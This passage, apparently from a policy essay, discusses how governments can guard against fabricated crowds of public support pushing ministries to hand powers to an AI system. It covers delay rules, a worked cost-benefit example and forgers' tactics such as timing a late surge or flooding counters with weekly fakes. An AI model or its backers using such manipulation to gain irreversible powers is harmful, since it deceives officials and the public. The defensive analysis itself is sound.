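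If the first estimate is wrong, a correction may not repair the damage. Supporters of a real movement will remember that officials called them fake, and their distrust will help the forger's next crowd. Unless the cascade is moving very quickly, taking a second day to count is often better than having to withdraw the first day's number.

### Slowing the decision instead

When a count can't be done fast enough, officials can still delay whatever the crowd is asking for. A law could require a ministry to wait two weeks before it hands any powers to an AI system based on claimed public support. The wait wouldn't stop private people from changing sides, but it would remove one reason to do so. If a ministry gives in on the first day, the AI becomes more likely to win, which gives opportunists a reason to join its side.

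Waiting for a count is worthwhile if it prevents more damage than the delay costs. Suppose a crowd has a one in five chance of being fake, acting on a fake crowd would do $100 million of damage, and each day of delay costs $1 million. A ten-day wait costs $10 million. If the count always catches a fake, the wait prevents $20 million of damage on average. If the count catches only half of all fakes, the wait breaks even. Officials don't usually know these numbers, but the calculation shows why waiting makes sense for decisions that are hard to undo and much less sense for something like a month's trial that anyone can cancel.

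Governments can also misuse a waiting period against real movements. In the autumn of 1989, East Germany's rulers offered "dialogue", hoping to get people off the streets. The marchers kept coming, but a smaller movement might lose heart while officials ordered one check after another. The law should therefore set a maximum length for the wait and specify what happens if no count is ready by then. Until there is a count, the safer rule is to refuse any power that officials could never take back, but to treat the crowd as real when it asks for permission to march.

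Attackers will plan around any fixed date. If a check takes ten days, a forger can produce the crowd nine days before the decision. The organizer could ignore support that arrives in the last ten days, but genuine campaigns also gain many supporters near a deadline, when they make their final appeals. A better rule would postpone the decision by ten days if an unusual surge arrives late. The organizer should allow only one extension, or a forger who wants to block the decision could keep producing surges.

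A forger could also overwhelm the counters by fabricating a new crowd every week. The $900 that FiftyPlusOne spent on its Mississippi interviews would buy 1,800 fake comments at the net neutrality campaign's price. Nobody can afford to spend that much checking every crowd. Counters would do better to save their fastest checks for crowds that somebody is about to act on, and check the rest later.
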